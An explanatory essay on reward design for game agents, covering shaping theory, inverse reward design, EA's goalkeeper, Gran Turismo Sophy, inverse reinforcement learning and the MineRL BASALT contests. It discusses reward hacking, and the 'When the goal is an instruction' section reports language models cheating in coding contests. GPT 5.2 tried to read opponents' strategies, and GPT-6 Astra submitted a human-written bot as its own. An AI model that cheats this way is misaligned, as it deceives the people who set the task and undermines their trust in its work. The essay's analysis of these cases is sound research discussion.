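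Potential-based shaping only prevents the agent from farming the added bonus, however. If the original reward already makes circling the best policy, as the score in CoastRunners did, circling remains the best policy after any amount of shaping. Because this kind of shaping never changes which policy is best, it can't supply a missing preference either. A designer who wants a goalkeeper to stop twitching needs to change the best policy, so the penalty for twitching can't be potential-based, and no theorem can establish whether it is the right penalty.

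Many agents keep a running estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose starting estimates already include the potential. The bonuses therefore give the agent a better first guess without changing the task. A good first guess can still matter in practice, because training often stops before an agent reaches the best policy.

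### How experts misdesign rewards

Most designers work by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch it play, adjust the numbers and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using computational experiments and a controlled study of experts designing rewards under conditions meant to resemble their usual work.

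Both parts of the study showed that designers can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm. A designer who tests every version with one algorithm keeps the version that suits that algorithm and its settings, so another algorithm may do badly with the same reward. The ball game built by Zhao and colleagues may be an example, since their agent wandered in its own half only after they changed the training algorithm. They did not test whether the reward had been tuned to the earlier algorithm.

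The experts also tended to judge each action in each state separately and give better ones higher rewards. But an agent maximises the total reward over time, so rewards in the right order can still lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose a designer rates scoring a goal at 1, having the ball near the opponent's goal at 0.3, and having it in midfield at 0.1. An agent that keeps the ball near the goal for ten decisions earns 3 points, while one that scores straight away earns 1 and gives the other side the ball. The best policy under this reward may be never to shoot. Booth and colleagues call a reward like this an invalid task specification, because even a perfect learning algorithm would not produce the intended behaviour.

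This problem is harder to fix than overfitting. A designer can address overfitting by testing a reward with several algorithms, but people aren't naturally good at adding up the consequences of a formula over hundreds of decisions.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers make such mistakes, an agent might do better not to take the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. In symbols,

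P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β × E[ true reward w* earned by an agent that follows w̃ in M̃ ] )

Here w̃ is the written reward, w* is what the designer truly wants, M̃ is the training environment, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the written reward carries no information, and at high values the designer nearly always writes a reward that works well in training. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true reward given the written one.

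Their example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training maps contain none. On those maps, the robot would behave the same way whether the true reward punished lava, ignored it or favoured it. The robot therefore can't infer from the written reward which of these the designer wants, even if the formula happens to give lava a value of zero.

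The robot still has to decide what to do about its uncertainty. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each step loses 1. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes seven steps and avoids it. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava losing 100 points, having no effect or gaining 100. The direct route then scores −94, 6 or 106, which averages 6, while the detour always scores 3. A robot that maximises its average score takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case score, which is the detour.

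The experiments used simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava made up 5% of the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The written reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and target, because it may label lava as a target.

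The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot might head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target where the two readings matched.

One version of the method links the written reward to imitation. The robot works out how an agent maximising the written reward would behave in training, then treats that behaviour as demonstrations and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the true reward. The more skilled the robot assumes the designer to be, the more of these simulated demonstrations it uses.

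Inverse reward design would probably not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling in the lagoon. The method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment and becomes unreliable elsewhere, but the lagoon was part of the game the agent trained on. An agent using the method would therefore infer that its designer wanted it to circle. The method is suited to loopholes that first appear after training, such as one on a new track.

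Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution has a drawback, because a robot planning for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. In an open-world game, where players expect characters to deal with new things, such an agent might seem timid. The researchers suggest that the robot could ask its designer about cases it is unsure of. Their experiments were also far from a commercial game, since they used small maps and rewards that are weighted sums of features, and required solving a planning problem many times.

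### When the goal is an instruction

Some recent agents play games without a reward formula. People give a language model a written task, and the model writes a program that plays the game. Unstated expectations cause problems with this approach too.

In LLM Skirmish, language models write code that controls units in one-on-one strategy games. The creator reported on HN Showcase that perhaps a third of the project's code was for securing the environment, because OpenAI's GPT 5.2 kept trying to read its opponents' strategies in advance.

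A similar case attracted more attention in October 2026. StarSkirmish is a fan-made contest in which each language model has an hour to write a bot that plays *StarCraft: Brood War*. On October 2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was competing against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a bot written by a person. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that Astra was struggling when it downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and used it in place of its own. The primary account is a post by Kai McPheeters, who runs the contest. He wrote that he was rolling back Astra's code so that it was "not contaminated", and let the model continue.

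Astra's goal in this contest came from an instruction, not a reward formula, and it was not learning from a StarCraft score over millions of games. The incident is therefore not reward hacking in the same sense as the boat's circling. OpenAI's earlier training may have made the model more likely to take such shortcuts, but the incident provides no evidence either way. It also does not support the headline's description of the model as frustrated.

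The resemblance is in what people took for granted. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) describes the task as building a bot, not importing a finished one. Most spectators would agree, but programmers routinely reuse other people's code, and in ordinary work a model that found a good existing program might be doing what its user wanted. Astra may have misjudged which rule applied, or recognised the rule and ignored it.

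It is also unclear how much Astra needed the copy. Kotzer reports that McPheeters said a few hours after the rollback that the model could now beat top bots. Two days later, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000 and answered that it could not.

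## Can careful reward design produce behaviour that people accept?

The boat in CoastRunners learned from the game's own score, which wasn't designed for training an agent. A studio that wants an opponent for its players can put much more work into a reward by consulting experts, watching the agent play, and changing the formula until people like how it plays. EA's goalkeeper and Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from the research company Sony AI, both reached commercial games this way, without learning from recordings of people.

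### Asking a goalkeeper what to reward

Sestini and colleagues chose the goalkeeper because its hand-coded behaviour was unrealistic and hard to maintain. They first asked a professional goalkeeper which situations keepers face in training, and recreated simple versions in the game. Then they asked how a real keeper would act in each one and wrote a reward from the answers. In outline, the reward for each decision is

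r = r_save + r_position − r_movement

The agent receives r_save only when it catches or deflects the ball. It can earn r_position at any time by staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal. The last term penalises noisy movement.

The reward includes the position term and the movement penalty mainly because the agent never tires. A real keeper has to save energy, but the agent can move constantly and make more saves by doing so. Recordings of real keepers would have shown how they limit their movement, without anyone having to explain it. With a hand-written reward, the designers had to notice that the game didn't model tiredness and find a substitute for it.

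The interviews provided knowledge that usually comes from demonstrations. For example, the professional explained that a keeper facing a lone striker should come forward to "close the space". Asking about concrete situations probably made such knowledge easier to put into words than asking for general rules would have. Interviews also suit this task because people who play football video games seldom control the keeper, and those who do may not move like a professional.

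The agent learned partly from recordings of the hand-coded keeper, but not from human play. Training had three phases, with 11, 18 and then 25 types of situation, from a slowly rolling ball to seven-against-seven play. At the start of each phase, the recordings made up half of every training batch. The agent used them to estimate which actions lead to reward, not to copy the keeper, and the team removed them early in each phase so that they wouldn't limit the agent. Training took 18 to 24 hours, while a standard version of the algorithm needed four days just to match the hand-coded keeper. Faster training helps with reward design because every change to the formula requires another training run.

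| Test | Trained keeper | Hand-coded keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the last phase's situations | 90.0% | 82.6% |
| Saves from automated shots | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Expert-written tests passed | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Saves against an experienced player | 54.12% | 48.27% |
| Goals conceded to that player | 25.25% | 29.10% |

The automated shots give the fairest comparison because the team had not designed either keeper around them. The results against a person are weaker evidence. They come from one experienced player, who took part in 400 short games without knowing which keeper was in goal. Even if there had been 400 games against each keeper, two equally good keepers would show a gap in saves this large about one time in ten.

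The player's opinion matters more for acceptance. The player called the trained keeper's movement "much more realistic" and enjoyed playing against it more. A professional goalkeeper also praised its positioning. However, Sestini and colleagues found that the trained keeper still moved more noisily than the hand-coded one, despite the penalties in its reward. They also didn't compare it with a human-controlled keeper, so "human-like" here means more human-like than the hand-coded keeper.

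### Writing tests as well as rewards

Experts also wrote 344 tests of the keeper's behaviour. Each test sets the positions, speeds and orientations of the players and the ball, then checks a condition. In one, a striker threatens the right post and the keeper must move towards it. In another, the ball is rolling towards the goal line and the keeper must reach it before the striker does. When testers find a new problem, they add a test for it so that they will notice if the problem returns in a later version of the agent.

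A test is easier to write than a reward term because the designer doesn't have to decide how many saves a fault is worth. It can also catch an agent that earns a high reward in an unacceptable way. But a keeper that runs to the correct post with a strange gait might still pass unless someone has also written a test for gait. The hand-coded keeper's higher pass rate is also less impressive because the team had designed most of the tests with that keeper in mind.

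When experts find a situation that the agent handles badly, the team can turn it into extra practice. It trains new networks on that situation alone, but takes half of each batch from the agent's earlier experience so that it keeps its other skills. Each repair takes three to six hours. Sestini and colleagues tried this on three especially difficult situations in turn, with these success rates:

| Situation | Before | After first repair | After second repair | After third repair |
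|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last phase of training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| First failure | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Second failure | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Third failure | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

The average rose from 33.0% to 55.2%. Sestini and colleagues consider 14% close to the best a keeper could do in the third situation. However, practising the first situation almost eliminated success in the second, and later repairs partly undid earlier ones. The procedure adds practice without changing the reward, so it suits an agent that lacks experience. If the reward favours the wrong action, more practice could make the fault worse.

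EA adopted the method for the next game in the series. EA (2026) calls the goalkeepers in EA SPORTS FC 26 the most lifelike in the series' history, but the company is describing its own product and provides no survey of players. Still, the release shows that a hand-written reward can satisfy a studio's designers and testers.

### Turning racing etiquette into penalties

Gran Turismo is a realistic racing series for PlayStation. Drivers are supposed to race hard without ramming each other, and human judges called stewards decide who is penalised after a collision. Their rules are ambiguous, and a decision can depend on how the collision affected each car's race. Alisa Devlic, a researcher on the Sophy project, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On From Nature Cover to Open Frontier* that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

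Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, list the terms they used instead:

| Term | What the agent gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Progress | gains the distance covered along the track, but nothing while off course |
| Passing | gains the distance it makes up on nearby opponents, and loses the distance they make up on it |
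| Off course | loses more the longer and faster it drives outside the track |
| Wall contact | loses more the longer and faster it scrapes a wall |
| Tyre slip | loses when its tyres slide away from the direction they point |
| Any collision | loses a fixed amount, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-ending | loses more the faster it runs into a car ahead |
| Unsporting collision | loses a further fixed amount for contact that is probably its own fault |

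The team adjusted the weights by hand for each of three tracks and left out some terms on some tracks. Each term addresses a particular problem. With only the progress reward, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent safely instead of overtaking. The passing reward fixed this, and because it is symmetrical, the agent can't gain reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking, the kind of loop the bicycle agent exploited.

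Collisions were harder to handle because the game registers contact between cars but not who was at fault. Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas that punished the agent according to its share of the blame. As the formulas assigned blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. Wurman and colleagues don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that an agent punished only for collisions judged to be its fault has no reason to avoid those that the formula attributes to another driver, and can even profit from them.

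The team therefore made the rule cruder. It penalised every collision, regardless of fault, and added a separate term for running into the car in front:

−Σᵢ cᵢ × aheadᵢ × ‖v − vᵢ‖²

Here cᵢ is 1 if the agent is touching opponent i and 0 otherwise, aheadᵢ is 1 if that opponent is in front and 0 otherwise, and v and vᵢ are the two cars' velocities. Doubling the difference in speed quadruples the penalty. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the Le Mans 24-hour race, raising the penalty for any collision made the agent drive timidly. The team added the unsporting-collision term there to discourage bad contact without discouraging overtaking.

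In July 2021, four copies of Sophy raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. Sophy had beaten top drivers' lap times when racing alone, but its team lost 86–70. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Gran Turismo that everyone had underestimated how hard it would be to get sportsmanship right without making the agent too aggressive or too timid. In October, Sophy's team won the rematch 104–52. The win can't be attributed to reward design alone, because the researchers had also enlarged the network, improved the training and chosen a better mix of opponents.

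Sophy's training opponents affected its sportsmanship as well as its speed. A human driver may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself has not learned to allow for this and runs into the back of the car. When Sophy trained against only the game's slower built-in drivers, it became too aggressive, and when it trained against an aggressive opponent, it became less competitive. The same reward can therefore produce acceptable or unacceptable driving, depending on the training opponents.

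The best evidence that the penalties worked comes from versions of the October agent that Wurman and colleagues trained without some of the collision terms. In races against the full version, these agents had more questionable collisions, and stewards and test drivers considered them much too unsportsmanlike. Even with the full version, Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact in the October race at Sarthe, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

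People also chose which trained agent would race. The researchers filtered saved versions by lap time and collisions, a committee reviewed the best ones, and test drivers raced against the finalists. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the researchers tried many rewards before the test drivers accepted the resulting agent. Sophy used that version for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a more competitive one. Sophy's acceptable driving therefore came partly from the reward formula and partly from people rejecting agents they didn't like.

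Players of Gran Turismo 7 first raced against Sophy in a limited event in February 2023, and Sophy became a permanent opponent that November. Researchers have also used human behaviour to evaluate it. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, selected only agents that spent less time touching other cars than a human champion did in their worst race. This sensibly sets a limit that no rulebook gives, but it counts a gentle bump and a deliberate shove equally if they last as long as each other.

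### Twenty terms for one game

Rewards can have many more terms than Sophy's. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its reward, which covered winning and about twenty other events and quantities, including gold, experience, health, deaths and the destruction of particular buildings. Killing an enemy hero had a negative weight because the gold and experience from a kill already earned so much reward that the designers wanted to reduce the total.

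The designers also had to decide how far each agent should care about its team-mates. They used a weight called "team spirit", written τ, to calculate the reward of agent i:

rᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the agent's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average reward. If one agent earns 1 point and its four team-mates earn nothing, it keeps the whole point at τ = 0. At τ = 0.5 it receives 0.6 and each team-mate receives 0.1, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. The designers began with a low τ so that each agent could learn which of its own actions earned rewards, then raised it to encourage teamwork.

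OpenAI's team wrote most of this reward at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game, and later made only small changes, so a long reward isn't necessarily hard to maintain. OpenAI Five had to win, which the team could check from the game's result. The goalkeeper and Sophy also had to look or race in a way that people would accept, so their designers needed people to judge one version after another.

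### Who finds the next fault?

Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021), in *Acting with Style*, argue that recognising a desired style is much easier than describing it mathematically. Even when a designer has a formula for the style, its weight in the reward is hard to choose. If the weight is too low, the agent's behaviour doesn't visibly change, and if it is too high, the agent neglects its task. Testing each new weight may take a large distributed training run, sometimes lasting weeks.

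The proposed remedy is to let designers set a minimum standard of performance on the task instead of a weight for the style. A designer could ask a racing agent to finish a level within 30 seconds and otherwise drive as recklessly as possible, and a program would then adjust the weights. A minimum is a better thing to ask a designer for than a weight, but someone still has to supply a measure of recklessness.

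Language models can now write reward formulas. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, gave GPT-4o a list of the game's variables and asked for rewards that would produce an agent that wins while obeying the rules and being a good sport. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents using videos and driving data. A person then commented on the agent it ranked best, and GPT-4o used the comments to write the next set of rewards.

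All ten runs of this process produced an agent that stayed within limits on contact with other cars and time off the track. Ma and colleagues set these limits at the worst values among five agents trained with Sophy's own reward. Three of the ten agents also finished higher on average than Sophy. When a language model supplied the comments instead of a person, only three of ten runs stayed within the limits.

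GPT-4.1 agreed with people who knew the game on 74% of driving comparisons, close to the 79% on which those people agreed with each other. But a person's comment can identify a fault that both agents share, which choosing the better agent doesn't reveal. The comments here came from one of the researchers, and a game designer without that background might have been less helpful. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and might need fewer comments.

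The experiment suggests that writing the formula is no longer the main difficulty in designing a reward by hand. Someone still has to notice that an agent cuts corners or bumps other cars, and realise that this matters. Ma and colleagues added the limit on time off the track because some agents were taking illegal shortcuts, which a limit on collisions alone would not have covered.

Players will also put an agent in situations that its designers never tried. In Gran Turismo 7, they can tune cars to extremes or fit a different engine. According to GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7’s Sophy AI Project Turns Five Years Old*, the team acknowledges that Sophy still struggles with such cars.

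## What can demonstrations convey that a designer cannot write down?

Sony AI needed stewards and test drivers to judge Sophy because nobody could write a complete description of sporting driving. But good drivers can race that way, so recordings of their races would contain thousands of examples. The main argument for imitation where a hand-written reward falls short is that an agent may be able to learn people's tacit preferences from demonstrations. These are things people want from play but do not or cannot state as rules.

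The argument for learning from demonstrations is that people know more than they can state, and their play reflects what they know. A model that predicts their play well must therefore encode some of that knowledge.

### How well each step holds up

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was that people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how.

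Even designers who can name everything they want have trouble writing a reward, because it must also specify how much each thing matters relative to the others. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of driving. Any driver knows that pedestrians matter more than stop signs, but few could say exactly how much more.

Still, people can explain a good deal of what they normally leave unsaid, as EA's interviews with a professional goalkeeper showed.

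The second step holds only where players act on what they want. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* illustrates this with a vase in a room that someone called Alice has been using. If the vase is intact, Alice probably made an effort to avoid it, which suggests that she cares about it. If the vase is dusty, we learn nothing about whether she likes dust, because dust settles without any effort. Similarly, a Minecraft player who walks round a field of crops gives some evidence of not wanting to trample it, while a player whose route never passes a field gives none. Play also reflects mistakes, habits, awkward controls and conventions between players.

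Suppose players carrying a bucket of water come to ledges with a good view and ledges without one equally often. They pour the water from 90% of the ledges with a good view and from 10% of the others. A model that ignores the view can do no better than predict a 50% chance of pouring at every ledge, which gives the players' choices an average log-probability of −0.69. A model that predicts 90% and 10% for the two kinds of ledge averages −0.33. Behaviour cloning maximises this average, so it favours the model that has learned to take the view into account.

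The advantage almost disappears when such decisions are rare. In one set of Minecraft recordings, players took an average of 84 seconds to make a waterfall, which is 1,680 actions at 20 per second. If they choose a ledge once in that time, learning how they choose raises the average score by only about 0.0002 per action. A network can predict most of the other actions by continuing whatever the player was just doing. It might also learn that players pour water from high places, which would predict their choices fairly well without any representation of the view. Good prediction therefore makes it more likely that a model has encoded a preference, but doesn't guarantee it.

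### Copying the action or inferring the goal

Behaviour cloning copies the buttons a player pressed, but an agent can instead learn to reproduce what those presses achieved. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, built an agent called Mirror that receives images of what should happen next and learns from its own practice which buttons produce that result. In the Atari games Assault and Zaxxon, the images came from an expert program that often pressed the fire button when no shot could follow. Mirror reproduced the shots without the useless presses, which a behaviour clone would have learned too, and outscored the expert by 10% in Assault and 25% in Zaxxon.

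Mirror still needs something else to show it the next step. An agent that knew the players' aim could work out the steps itself, even after the game changed. If a designer widens the goal in a football game, a keeper that copies where people used to stand will leave a gap, while one that has inferred that people want to prevent goals can find better positions by practising. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer such an aim from demonstrations and express it as a reward.

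Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards would make an observed policy the best one. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s′) be the total discounted reward that the expert would collect from state s′ onwards. The expert's action a* in state s is best if, for every alternative a,

Σ [ P(s′ | s, a*) − P(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′) ≥ 0

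where the sum runs over all states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In words, no alternative leads to better states on average.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these conditions, since V is then zero too. As The Gradient explains, Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the expert's actions beat the next best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards that gives most states a reward of zero. These criteria are sensible ways to choose among the candidates, but the demonstrations don't show that they pick the reward the expert actually had.

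In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that an agent can perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. They described play by a list of features, such as distance covered and seconds of contact with other cars, and assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them. If the agent's average total for each feature equals the expert's, their average rewards are also equal, whatever the weights are.

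This means the designer doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress one second of contact is worth, but they still have to list the features. If good drivers also leave a rival room at the edge of the track and no feature records that, the agent can match the drivers' total for every feature and still force others off. Later methods use a neural network to learn the features, which reduces this problem but needs more data.

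### Allowing for mistakes

Real players don't always choose the best action. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by assuming that better sequences of play are more likely but not certain:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp( reward of the trajectory )

A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions. Suppose a player can make a waterfall in three places, and each place leads to one trajectory.

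| Place | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cliff | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| Low ledge | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Flat ground | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

Inverse reinforcement learning does this calculation in reverse, inferring rewards from players' choices. If 67% of players choose the cliff and 24% the ledge, the cliff must be worth log(67/24), or about 1 point, more than the ledge. The method can recover only the differences between rewards, because adding 5 points to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

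In a real game nobody can list every trajectory, so the program finds the weights by repeated correction. It starts with some weights θ, works out how an agent with that reward would play, and compares the agent's play with people's:

θ ← θ + α ( people's average features − agent's average features )

With all weights at zero, the agent chooses each of the three places a third of the time. People choose the cliff more often than that, so its weight goes up, and they choose flat ground less often, so its weight goes down. The weights stop changing when the agent's averages match people's.

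Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the simple formula suits only games without chance. In a game with dice, it makes the agent favour actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. The corrected version rewards variety only in the agent's own choices, not in how the dice fall.

Both versions treat mistakes as random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a chess player regularly overlooks bishops that capture by moving backwards, and so loses the queen in 80% of the positions where this threat arises. If the method learned only from these positions, it would estimate that losing the queen is worth about 1.4 points (log(80/20)) more to the player than keeping it. The player's other games would lower this estimate, but the method still could not identify the blind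 spot.

### Did the player want to lose the queen?

A spectator would say that this player wants to win and has a weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the moves alone cannot justify that conclusion. They split a player into a reward R, which is what the player wants, and a planner p, which turns R into moves and contains all the player's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), and many different pairs of R and p give the same policy.

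| Explanation | What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | to win | plans sensibly but overlooks some threats |
| Rational | to make exactly these moves, including the ones that lose the queen | picks the most wanted move |
| Anti-rational | to avoid exactly these moves | picks the least wanted move |
| Indifferent | nothing | makes these moves whatever the reward |

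The last three are easy to build. For the rational player, the reward is 1 for whatever move the human makes in each position and 0 for every other move, so a planner that picks the highest reward reproduces the human's games exactly. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pick the lowest value produces the same moves. For the indifferent player, the reward is always zero and the moves are written into the planner.

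Watching more games doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the player would do in every possible position, and all four explanations agree on every move. More observation can reduce other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, address one of them by observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. But they assume a particular form of nearly rational choice, and that assumption is in doubt here.

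The natural reply is that the anti-rational chess player is an absurdly contrived idea and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Running any planner on its reward produces the policy, so a program for a pair (p, R) is also nearly a program for π. Turning π into the indifferent pair takes only a few more lines. Therefore

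K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant ≤ K(p, R) + a slightly larger constant

for every pair that fits, including the ordinary explanation. The indifferent player is about as simple as any explanation can be, and similar reasoning covers the rational and anti-rational players. Simplicity also can't distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose and plans backwards, since reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program.

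These results require a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They reason that a full account of someone's biases needs many details that the moves don't determine. For the chess player, it would have to include how much worse the blind spot gets under time pressure, and which losses were errors rather than gambles.

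An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. One such assumption, built into the maximum-entropy formula, is that people choose better options more often, which rules out the anti-rational player. Another possible assumption is that people get closer to what they want when they have longer to think. Under that assumption, if the player keeps the queen in slow games and loses it in fast ones, losing it was a mistake. Neither assumption follows from the moves, but both are easy to accept in chess.

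Looking inside the player might also help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who stays in a poker hand against Bob either to win money or to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases. If we could see that her decision depended on the odds given by her cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But to see that, we would have to know which part of her brain represented the odds.

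The result matters less in practice than it might seem, because people agree fairly well on what others want and would gladly let a program make the same assumptions. The difficulty is greatest where tacit preferences matter most. A designer can safely assume that chess players want to win, but if a Minecraft player puts a waterfall beside a dead tree, it is hard to tell whether the player liked it there or was careless.

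The result also doesn't apply directly to behaviour cloning, which doesn't have to separate what the player wants from the player's mistakes. A clone of the chess player loses the queen as often as the player does. So demonstrations can convey a tacit preference to an agent without anyone identifying it, but the agent copies the player's errors along with it.

### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

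The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) contests of 2021 and 2022 tested how much agents can learn about such preferences. The organisers gave competitors four Minecraft tasks described in English, with no reward function.

| Task | What the instructions ask for | Time limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | get inside a cave without digging down to one | 3 min | 1 min |
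| Waterfall | build a "beautiful" waterfall and "take a scenic picture" of it | 5 min | 1.4 min |
| Animal pen | fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 min | 2 min |
| House | build a house in the village's style in a suitable place, without harming the village, and show it from all sides | 12 min | 6.5 min |

Minecraft has no camera, so an agent takes a picture of the waterfall by ending the game while looking at it. A program can easily check whether water is on the screen, but not whether anyone would want the picture.

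Competitors could train on recordings of people doing the tasks. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues describe this dataset in *BEDD* and report 361 hours of play in nearly 14,000 videos. They class 95% of the attempts as successes, but this means only that the player chose to end the game instead of dying or running out of time, so some of the recorded waterfalls may be ugly.

To score the agents, people watched two videos of the same task and chose the better attempt. A rating system similar to Elo turned these choices into scores, which the organisers rescaled for each task and averaged. The scores show only how entries compare with others in the same year.

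In 2021 the top teams used very different methods. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team KAIROS won with a score of 0.67. Its agent learned to navigate by imitation, recognised its surroundings with a network trained on about 82,000 labelled images, and followed hand-written scripts for much of the rest. The runner-up, Obsidian, scored 0.61 with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that used only the demonstrations. The organisers' behaviour-cloning baseline scored −0.21. Obsidian's result is good evidence that demonstrations contain usable information about tasks for which nobody has written a reward. However, all the agents were far from human level, and no team made much progress on the house-building task.

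For 2022 the organisers supplied VPT, an OpenAI model that had already learned to play Minecraft from online videos. The behaviour-cloning baseline was VPT with further training on the demonstrations. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these scores, based on 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges:

| Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
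|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | expert player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | expert player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | scripts and learned parts | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | copying from similar recorded moments | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | improved cloning | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | plain cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
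| KAIROS | imitation and a reward learned from preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | reward learned from preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The two experts co-wrote *BEDD*, so they knew the tasks unusually well. Typical players might have scored lower, but the experts' lead over the best agent is too large for this familiarity to explain much of it.

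GoUp, the winner, used whichever method suited each part of a task. A version of VPT trained on the cave videos moved the agent around. Other networks, trained on images the team had labelled by hand, detected caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts then built pillars, walls and doors with fixed sequences of actions. The team could write down how to build an acceptable house, but needed examples to train a network to recognise a good building site.

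GoUp's scripts scored 1.11 on the house task, which the organisers had meant to be the hardest of the four, while UniTeam scored 0.04 by copying people. This counts against the tacit-preference argument as a practical guide. The waterfall task, however, supports the argument. *BEDD* reports that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to people's but did poorly on every other criterion, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. The designers had specified how to pour the water but had not captured what makes a waterfall worth photographing.

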